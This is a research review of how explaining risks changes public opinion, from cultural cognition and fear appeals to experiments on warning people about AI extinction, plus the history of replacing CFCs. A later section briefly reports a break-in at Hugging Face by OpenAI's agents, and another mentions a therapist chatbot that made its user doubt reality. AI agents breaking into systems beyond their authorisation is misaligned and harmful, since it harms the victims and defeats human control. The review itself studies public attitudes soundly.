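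The questionnaire also measured people's values. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference, while communitarians think society should look after its members and may limit their choices to do so. Hierarchical people are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and egalitarians want to reduce them.

| Average rating | Short description only | Also read benefits and risks |
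|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The average did not change because the two sides moved in opposite directions and their shifts cancelled out. Kahan and colleagues think people fit their beliefs about risk to their values. People who like free markets have a reason to doubt that a new product is dangerous, because the danger would justify restricting business, while people who distrust big companies have a reason to believe the product is dangerous.

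The shifts were small, however. The two groups at the bottom of the table were about a quarter of a point apart on a four-point scale. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the expected direction to count as statistically significant. They published the experiment in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), and it became a standard argument against the deficit model, although 350 people reading two paragraphs is limited evidence for such a broad argument.

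In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, a later survey, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether people who understand science better are less divided. They had 1,540 Americans rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, then take a science quiz and solve some mathematical puzzles. The best scorers worried very slightly less than the others, though they should have worried most if ignorance explained why people weren't worried.

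This average combined two opposite trends. Better scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among the people who knew the most science, and the same was true of nuclear power. But most of the gap had little to do with knowledge. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15, and correlations of around 0.1 add little to a gap that size.

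Kahan's explanation is that it can be sensible to believe what your friends believe. One person's opinion of climate change has no effect on the climate. But an Oklahoma oil refinery worker who worries about climate change might lose friends, and so might a Boston professor who calls it a hoax. People who are good with evidence may just be better at finding reasons to agree with the people around them.

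### Do these results hold up?

That last claim has not held up well. Its main support was another experiment by Kahan, in which people read about a study comparing cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The results were in a table of four numbers that was easy to misread, and Kahan's team varied which conclusion the numbers supported. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the correct conclusion suited their politics, but lost that advantage when it didn't.

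In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five topics, including gun control and immigration. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, so political bias did affect their answers. But people who were good with numbers were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer, and they were no more biased than others.

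Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the original result (in Australia), six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. The failures included a test by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) of 746 Western Europeans' views on immigration. Kahan had blamed such failures on small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample about twice the size of the original, and checked beforehand that one of the original researchers thought it was good enough.

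Another of the failures concerned the pandemic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) showed 1,114 Americans similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well, whichever way the answer pointed. The parties divided over lockdowns even though their voters could read the data.

None of this directly contradicts the nanotechnology experiment or the climate survey, which used different methods. Other researchers have found the climate pattern again. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked at six subjects in a large American survey. Liberals and conservatives with more education or science knowledge disagreed more about stem cells, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change, although the climate result came from only 141 people. Educated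 people may be more confident in their opinions, whatever those are, which would explain the pattern without clever self-deception.

Drummond and Fischhoff found no such pattern for nanotechnology or GM food. This makes it harder to generalise from the 2006 experiment, which was about nanotechnology. Kahan and colleagues had warned that nanotechnology might become politically divisive like nuclear power, but it didn't. Kahan's own Cultural Cognition Project accepts that not every risk divides people in this way. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (2022) similarly reports that the most educated people were more divided over the facts of global warming, but not over those of immigration.

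Information about a risk often seems to divide people once the subject is associated with one political side. Before then, it probably does a little good and little harm, which is a reason to explain a risk early.

### Knowledge and confidence about GM food

GM food is the best subject for testing the deficit model in its original form, because experts and the public disagree strongly about it, but Democrats and Republicans do not. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88 percent of American scientists said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public.

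In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions on science, such as whether all plants and animals have DNA. The strongest opponents scored lowest on the questions and rated their own understanding highest. Compared with people who had no objection, they scored about 8 points lower on a scale from −45 to 45 and rated their understanding about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

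In France and Germany, strong opponents also claimed to understand more, but their actual scores were only slightly lower, and the difference could have been due to chance. The results on climate change showed no clear pattern either. A quiz on electrons and DNA does not test things that some opponents care about, such as who owns the seed, though most of those asked gave food safety as their main reason. Fernbach and colleagues conclude that the people with the most to learn from a campaign are the least likely to listen to it, because they think they already know the subject.

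Labeling genetically modified (GM) food may have reduced opposition to it more than teaching people about it could. In July 2016 Vermont became the first American state to require labels on GM food, with wording such as "produced with genetic engineering". Food companies had fought the law because they feared a label would look like a warning. In a 2018 study, the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk used surveys of 7,871 people to compare opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. Opposition in Vermont fell by 19 percent relative to the rest of the country.

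The label gave people a choice, and people tolerate risks better when they can avoid them. It may also have suggested that the companies had nothing to hide, though it included no information about whether the food was safe. One small state is limited evidence, however, and a federal law overrode Vermont's rule within weeks, although some companies kept their labels. In Europe, supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients, so few shoppers had the chance to get used to a label.

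### Fear and efficacy

Health campaigners have long used *fear appeals*, messages that warn of a danger to get people to act, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Many people in public health worry that these appeals make the audience avoid the message.

Frightening messages work better than their reputation suggests. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments on 27,372 people, who had seen a frightening message, a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the typical person who saw one ended up further in that direction than about 61 percent of the people who didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which frightening messages backfired and found none.

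Frightening messages worked better when they also gave people *efficacy*, the belief that a proposed action would work and that they could carry it out. The average effect was 0.43 when messages did this and 0.21 when they did not. People who are frightened but see no way to reduce the danger can only reduce their fear, perhaps by deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

An experiment at Yale University in the 1960s shows how much practical instructions can matter. The psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students either a gruesome or a mild booklet urging them to get a tetanus injection. Some students also got a map showing the campus health centre and a request to plan when they would go. The gruesome version made students more likely to say they intended to get the injection, but not more likely to get it. Among students who got the practical instructions with a booklet,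 28 percent had the injection, compared with 3 percent of those who got only a booklet. They were final-year students, and most of them surely knew where the health centre was already. But the instructions did not work without a warning, as nobody went in a group that got them and no booklet about the danger.

Most of this research concerns things that one person can do, such as getting an injection or giving up smoking. In the spring of 2020, governments could likewise tell nearly everyone to stay at home. But nobody can restrict a technology alone. A person who wants a dangerous technology restricted has to believe that a law would work, that enough other people will demand it, and perhaps that other countries will go along. There is much less evidence on whether messages can build these beliefs.

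### From belief to action

One of the simplest ways to explain a risk is to say that experts agree about it. At least 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, but most people underestimate this figure. In 2024 the psychologist Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people the figure in an experiment with 10,527 participants in 27 countries. This corrected much of the mistake, raising people's estimates of agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about climate change shifted by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the message had no direct effect on their support for public action.

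Telling people that climate scientists agree had the largest effect on what they thought scientists believed, a smaller effect on their own beliefs, and the smallest on what they wanted governments to do. The message worked best on people who had not heard it before or who distrusted climate scientists, so it could persuade people who were not already convinced. But it can only be used where experts do agree.

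Another climate experiment the same year went further by measuring whether people took action. The psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured four outcomes, and a different message or exercise worked best for each.

| What they measured | Most effective approach | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects feel close to home | +2.3% |
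| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information online | Frightening or saddening people | +12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | None | No increase |

For the last of these, people could do a dull number task, and each page they finished paid for a real tree. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of it, and several made them do less. This may be partly because people who had just finished one exercise had less patience for another. The changes in belief and policy support were small, partly because most participants already believed in climate change and favoured acting on it.

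Fear was much better at getting people to pass a message on than at changing what they believed or did. Jacob Coxon's resignation post fits this, since it spread widely while Americans' opinion of AI barely changed that month.

Planting trees doesn't help pass a restriction the way voting for it, writing to a legislator or giving money does, and none of these experiments measured those political actions. A 2.6 percent change in policy support could matter a great deal if opinion were evenly split and a referendum were coming, but it would matter much less where most people already favour the policy and few of them vote on it.

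### Does raising alarm work differently?

Much of the research on technology covers attempts to reassure people about things that experts thought were safe. People who want to restrict a dangerous technology need to raise concern instead, and the failure of reassurance does not mean that warnings will fail too.

There are good reasons to think people are easier to alarm than to reassure. In 2002 the economists John Fox, Dermot Hayes and Jason Shogren published an experiment on irradiated pork, which is treated with radiation to kill parasites. They gave American shoppers an ordinary pork sandwich and let them bid real money to exchange it for an irradiated one. A favourable description raised the bids and an unfavourable one lowered them. When shoppers read both, the bids fell, even though the unfavourable description came from a campaign group and was not written scientifically. Trust seems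 to work similarly. Slovic, whose map of hazards showed how much people dreaded nuclear power, also asked people how various news stories about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. They said bad news would lower their trust more than good news would raise it.

Alarm can also change policy views. When psychologists corrected people's mistakes about exponential growth in March 2020, support for social distancing rose. But the epidemic was already closing schools, and the warning wasn't about something people liked. People are less receptive to warnings about a useful technology because they tend to think the things they like are safe, a tendency called the affect heuristic. Climate change is the closest precedent for a warning about future harm from products people enjoy, and single messages about it have had small effects.

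Even the pork experiment was an easy test, because the shoppers who turned down the irradiated sandwich already had an ordinary one.

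## What happens when the risks of AI are explained to people?

Explaining the dangers of AI usually makes people slightly more worried about them. Researchers have shown this several times since 2023, mostly by giving people something short to read and questioning them immediately afterwards. Fewer experiments have tested whether the worry makes people want restrictions, and very few have tested whether it leads anyone to act.

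### What people believe

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes one of the early tests, an informal series of four polls with about 570 people in total and 500 in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or take away most of its power, read one of eleven arguments for worrying about AI, and then gave a second estimate. In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The initial estimates were already fairly high, with an average of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent.

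Some of the changes in people's estimates were noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling, although only two other arguments did less to raise their estimates. One participant called an argument fairly compelling and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

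In the first of the four polls, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. The sample was small, but the result is a warning to campaigners, because in a real political fight the public also hears from the other side. In the main poll, an argument from expert opinion performed worst. One reader of the results thought this was because it gave 5 percent as an example of experts' estimates, which may have led people who had started higher to lower theirs.

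In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, about 100 people spent an average of three minutes on short explanations of catastrophic risk, and 79 percent said afterward that they were more concerned. But Wilson asked people whether they had changed their minds, and people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher wants. When AI Impacts instead compared people's answers before and after, most people gave the same answers both times.

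Much better evidence comes from three experiments in 2024 on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with a short opening text, either all about catastrophe, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read different content in the same tone.

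The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but that result could be due to chance given how many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made. The effects are small, but people saw only five headlines, and the effect appeared in more than one experiment.

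Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In their first experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause present harms. In the second, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger, and all the groups in it thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

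This is good evidence that one person can worry about both extinction and harms like bias or deepfakes. But people who complain about distraction are often thinking of newspapers, which have one front page, and legislatures, which can hold only so many hearings. Extinction could crowd out the other harms there even if no reader cares less about them, and an experiment on individual readers can't test that.

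A longer explanation might do more than five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections Kestin had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

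The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median makes the change look larger than it was because people chose from wide ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and the middle person moved up by one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 percent before the event to 96 percent afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73 to 85 percent.

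These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, so their estimates were high even before the talk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent in answer to nearly the same question. The Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. There was no control group. Forty people answered the first survey but have no matching second one, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't convince them. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he was helping to evaluate his own talk.

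The most useful result is the difference between people who were new to the arguments and people who already knew them. The table omits one person, who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
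| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups are tiny, and 20 percent of the experts is two people. But the pattern makes sense and matches the finding that telling people about the consensus among climate scientists works best on those who haven't heard of it. It also suggests that explaining the risk of extinction would have less effect now than in March, since far more people have heard the case.

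Discussion can also make people like AI more. Meta sponsored a deliberation in four countries about how chatbots should behave, with a control group of 1,108 people who only filled in the surveys. In every country, more participants saw AI positively afterwards than before. The deliberation did not include a long explanation of why superintelligence would kill them.

### Which policies people support

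Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, ran one of the first experiments to ask about policy as well as belief. Roniger gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One was frightening and described only the risks, one was hopeful and emphasised efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The effect would probably have been larger if readers had found the article as credible as the others. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who felt hopeful after reading were less inclined to want a pause.

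The frightening article had less of an advantage when Roniger asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for such an agency, and the hopeful one raised it at least as much as the frightening one. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to believe that regulation would work. As with fear appeals in general, people seem more willing to support a remedy when they think it will help.

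Roniger wrote only one article for each emotion, so the articles may have differed in other ways that affected the results. Roniger also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, and called the work "highly imperfect". The result about efficacy is plausible and useful, but it should be tested in a larger experiment with several articles of each kind.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta ran a larger experiment on a much more immediate danger, AI's effect on the environment. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), they gave some of their 2,142 American participants a favourable text about how AI saves energy, and others an unfavourable text about how much energy it uses. The table shows how each group differed from participants who read no text.

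| Change in points | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Belief and support for regulation were both measured from −100 to 100, and the unfavourable text changed belief more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The favourable text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, but that drop could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found a 6-point drop among people who got the favourable text from a journalist, which was statistically significant on a one-tailed test. Most answers were almost the same whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

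The favourable text raised support for subsidies much more than it lowered support for regulation, probably because both the text and the subsidies were about saving energy in buildings. A warning about AI may likewise raise support for a rule that clearly addresses the risk it describes, but have little effect on support for other rules. The unfavourable text also lowered people's expectations of AI's benefits for humanity by 10.5 points. The affect heuristic would explain this, but so would the text's focus on AI in general.

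Surveys show a much closer link between fear and support for restrictions than the experiments do. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. They measured perceived risk by asking how far people agreed with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm future generations. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and at 0.64 with support for bans, including a ban on AI smarter than humans.

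A correlation of 0.64 means that people one standard deviation more worried than average are typically 0.64 standard deviations more supportive of bans. Bullock and colleagues put the figure at 0.59 after adjusting for trust, politics, age and other differences. Neither figure establishes that raising perceived risk would be enough to increase support for bans.

Even if that link were entirely causal, one message would have little effect. A message that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support for bans by 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12 standard deviations, which is a fifth of a point on the survey's seven-point scale. A campaign would have to raise people's fears repeatedly to produce a large shift this way.

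Some of the link is surely not cause and effect. A person who dislikes AI has a reason both to call it dangerous and to want it banned. The survey's wording may also have added to the correlation. All the statements about risks and bans were phrased so that agreeing meant more worry or more support, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Bullock and colleagues checked for this sort of problem and found the result reassuring, but they accept that the check can't rule it out.

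The same survey gives some support to Roniger's point about efficacy. People who scored higher on a combined measure of trust in government and belief that governments can regulate AI were more in favour of slowing AI and banning the most advanced kinds, after Bullock and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Germans seem to hold similar views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people and found that support for legal rules on AI was strongly linked to people's politics and to whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Neither this survey nor the American one can show which opinion caused which.

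Some advice to campaigners also rests on a belief that harm is avoidable. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises them to explain how people could design AI differently instead of telling stories in which harm is inevitable. The advice draws partly on experiments with 7,867 American adults, which measured people's understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm. These experiments are a poor guide to how people now react to a warning about superintelligence, because they tested only messages about bias in AI and ran between July 2022 and March 2023, when many participants would never have used a chatbot.

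People may support many AI policies without being frightened first. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played recorded arguments about AI to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch a system off in a crisis.

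Polling supports the same conclusion. In June, 86 percent of likely voters, and 83 percent of Republicans, told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, so a message about the risks can't add much support. In the same poll, support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the institute described it. That 19-point gap is far larger than the effect of most of these messages, though part of it may reflect real disagreement about policy, because the least popular version was specifically about national-security testing. Anyone who wants a rule passed may gain more from choosing the right rule and describing it well than from explaining the danger again.

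### What people would do

Public support for restricting AI was already widespread before most of these experiments, so campaigners have become more interested in what makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

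Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, though the mental health average was lowered by one odd message about a therapist chatbot that made its user doubt what was real. Extinction ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

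This method makes people choose between messages, which is useful because people asked to rate messages one by one tend to rate them all highly. But it shows only which messages people prefer. The ranking of the six themes could be the same whether all of them would send people out to protest or none would. There was also no control group, and saying that a message would make you act is very different from acting. In the researchers' own focus groups, for example, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely thought of it as a political matter and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

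A British experiment in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the results on an index where the strongest theme is 100.

| Harm people read about | Willingness to act |
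|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is easy, but it is still an action, which makes this the most valuable experiment here for anyone trying to start a movement. However, the petition figure covers all participants and the ranking comes from the index, so people who read about extinction didn't necessarily sign less often. The index also doesn't show the size of the gap, since scores of 14 and 100 could reflect a large difference in willingness or a small one stretched by the scale.

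Extinction ranked last in both studies, and because they used different methods in different countries, that result is probably real. Jobs ranked first in America but well behind the environment in Britain. The American study didn't test messages about the environment, so these results may not conflict. The ranking also changes with the news. During the British fieldwork there was a scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok, and participants wrote much more about children's safety in the week the scandal peaked.

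The forum post gives another example of the same pattern. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since going to a protest takes most of a day and signing a petition takes a minute. The people in Pennsylvania could also succeed by stopping a single building. Social Change Lab's own funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists as a possible failure that messages which work in an experiment won't work outside it.

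### Do the effects last?

Hardly anyone has checked whether explaining the risks of AI changes people's beliefs for long. Kestin and Soares surveyed people as the event ended, and Hoes and Gilardi questioned each person only once and didn't invite them back for the later experiments. A change that fades within days is not much use to someone who needs votes months later.

Research on political advertising gives reason for doubt. In 2006, the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded a campaign for governor of Texas to randomize where and when it ran some of its television advertisements. The advertisements sharply raised support for the candidate, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

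Long conversations may be more persuasive. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot, which responded to each person's reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still that much lower two months later. But the chatbot was correcting a mistake with facts, whereas someone explaining the danger of superintelligence is asking people to accept a disputed forecast. There seems to be no comparable trial of persuading people to accept such a forecast.

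Citizens' assemblies give people even more time. In Switzerland, 40 people spent four days discussing AI in 2025 and wrote 20 proposals, according to EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. In a survey connected with the assembly, 81 percent of respondents named malicious uses of AI as a concern and 77 percent named deepfakes, ahead of privacy and jobs. The assembly shows that ordinary people can produce detailed policy once someone has explained the subject to them, but not how much the explanation changed their minds. Forty people willing to give up four days are also not typical of a country.

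### Extinction or nearer harms?

These results have added to a long argument among people who want AI restricted about which risks to emphasize. Some think campaigners should talk openly about extinction because it is the most important danger. Others think they should start with jobs, children and electricity bills because those are what the public cares about.

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with nearer harms. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly on messages about AI. The explanation about death is the weakest. It comes from the theory that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. In 2022 a group of 21 laboratories tested about 2,200 people and failed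 to reproduce one of the theory's standard results. Frightening messages in general also work better than the theory would suggest. The explanation about experience is more convincing, because a parent can easily picture a child who confides in a chatbot.

They plan to use public anger about nearer harms to get rules that also help with larger ones. A law prompted by chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, might require companies to test their systems before release, let in outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. As a precedent, the forum post cites the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful material on social media. The campaign that followed helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the kind of material she saw.

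It could also lead only to parental controls, as Trippenbach and colleagues concede. A law that keeps children away from companion chatbots does not stop a company from training a superintelligence, and anger about a chatbot or a data centre does not give people a particular reason to support a pause. In Roniger's experiment, the frightening article about catastrophe increased support for a pause the most. So the better message depends partly on which restriction the campaigner wants.

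The effect of an explanation also depends on the audience. With a team of three, the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures by arguing that AI could cause extinction. Legislators have the time to hear a long argument and the power to act on it, and they don't need it to relate to daily life. The choice of argument also raises a question of honesty, because campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk only about water use are hiding their reasons. Their opponents will readily point this out.

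Events in the autumn of 2026 weakened the claim that the public will not listen to talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues had expected most people to dismiss a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's resignation post had people discussing extinction in ordinary conversation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from September in which most Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity.

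But the autumn didn't show that the risk of extinction gets people to act, which was the more important half of the claim. Americans' overall view of AI barely changed that September, and the restriction voters imposed in November was on data centres. Their fears were also mostly about more immediate risks. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported a spring survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. CBS News found in September that people were hopeful about scientific advances from AI and worried about jobs.

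The focus groups at Engagious suggest one reason extinction became easier to believe. In July, participants heard a recorded argument that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. (Expert opinion had also done badly in the AI Impacts polls.) By the August groups, the details of the break-in at Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that people had treated as speculation in July now seemed plausible.

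This was not an experiment. The groups were small, people were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding a line admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. A randomized trial could give a few thousand people either the executives' warnings or the story of the break-in and measure which works better. If the difference holds up, the two camps have much less to argue about, because the break-in is both a present event and evidence about a future danger. Fabrizio Gilardi, who co-wrote the paper on the headline experiments, made a similar point in a University of Zurich statement, arguing that public debate should not be "either-or".

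Engagious recommends telling people first about present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then about the break-in, then about the catastrophes that could follow, and finally about specific rules. The last step mattered most to conservatives. They distrusted the idea of "more regulation", but after hearing the rest they grudgingly accepted particular rules. Some of the conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

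## Does offering an alternative make restriction easier to accept?

Campaigners who can't make people more afraid of a technology can try to make it easier to give up by offering a *substitute*, another product or method that gives most of the same benefit with less risk. The best-known success is the replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges that damaged the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Countries have stopped making almost all CFCs, and few people noticed the change because their fridges still worked.

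### How the world gave up CFCs

CFCs began as a safer substitute themselves. Early fridges ran on gases that could poison people or catch fire, and CFCs, which came into use in 1928, did neither. They were also cheap, so manufacturers put them in air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, called the theory speculative but promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger.

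According to Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Sunstein points out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that spray cans are not central to anyone's life. People could also buy pump sprays that did the same job. European governments mostly refused to follow, partly because their chemical companies expected to lose money and jobs.

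Years of inaction followed this easy victory. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, such as refrigeration, for which there was no cheap replacement. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont helped organise a lobby against the plan. The lobby was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest once the spray cans changed, scientists had lowered their estimates of the damage, and Ronald Reagan's new administration disliked regulation. DuPont later explained that it had expected any harm to come gradually, leaving time for more research before further regulation.

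In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a large or sudden loss, and scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. But the ozone "hole" frightened people in a way that a gradual decline had not.

DuPont changed sides in September 1986 and called for international limits on CFCs. Its scientists had calculated that growing use would cause serious ozone loss, and its managers expected strict American rules if they did nothing. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit mattered too. The spray-can ban had left American companies with more factories than they needed, and CFCs no longer made much money. The replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted CFCs.

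In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the late 1990s. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join, so a company could not escape the rules by moving to one of them. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

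Accounts differ on how willingly DuPont accepted restrictions. Smith (1998) describes the company as lobbying from 1986 for a binding treaty and then for a stronger one. Maxwell and Briscoe think it accepted a weak treaty to avoid tougher American law. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* accuses it of campaigning against effective controls even after the treaty was signed.

Governments replaced the Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out in 1990 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The treaty has since ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) projects that the ozone layer will recover by 2066.

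### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

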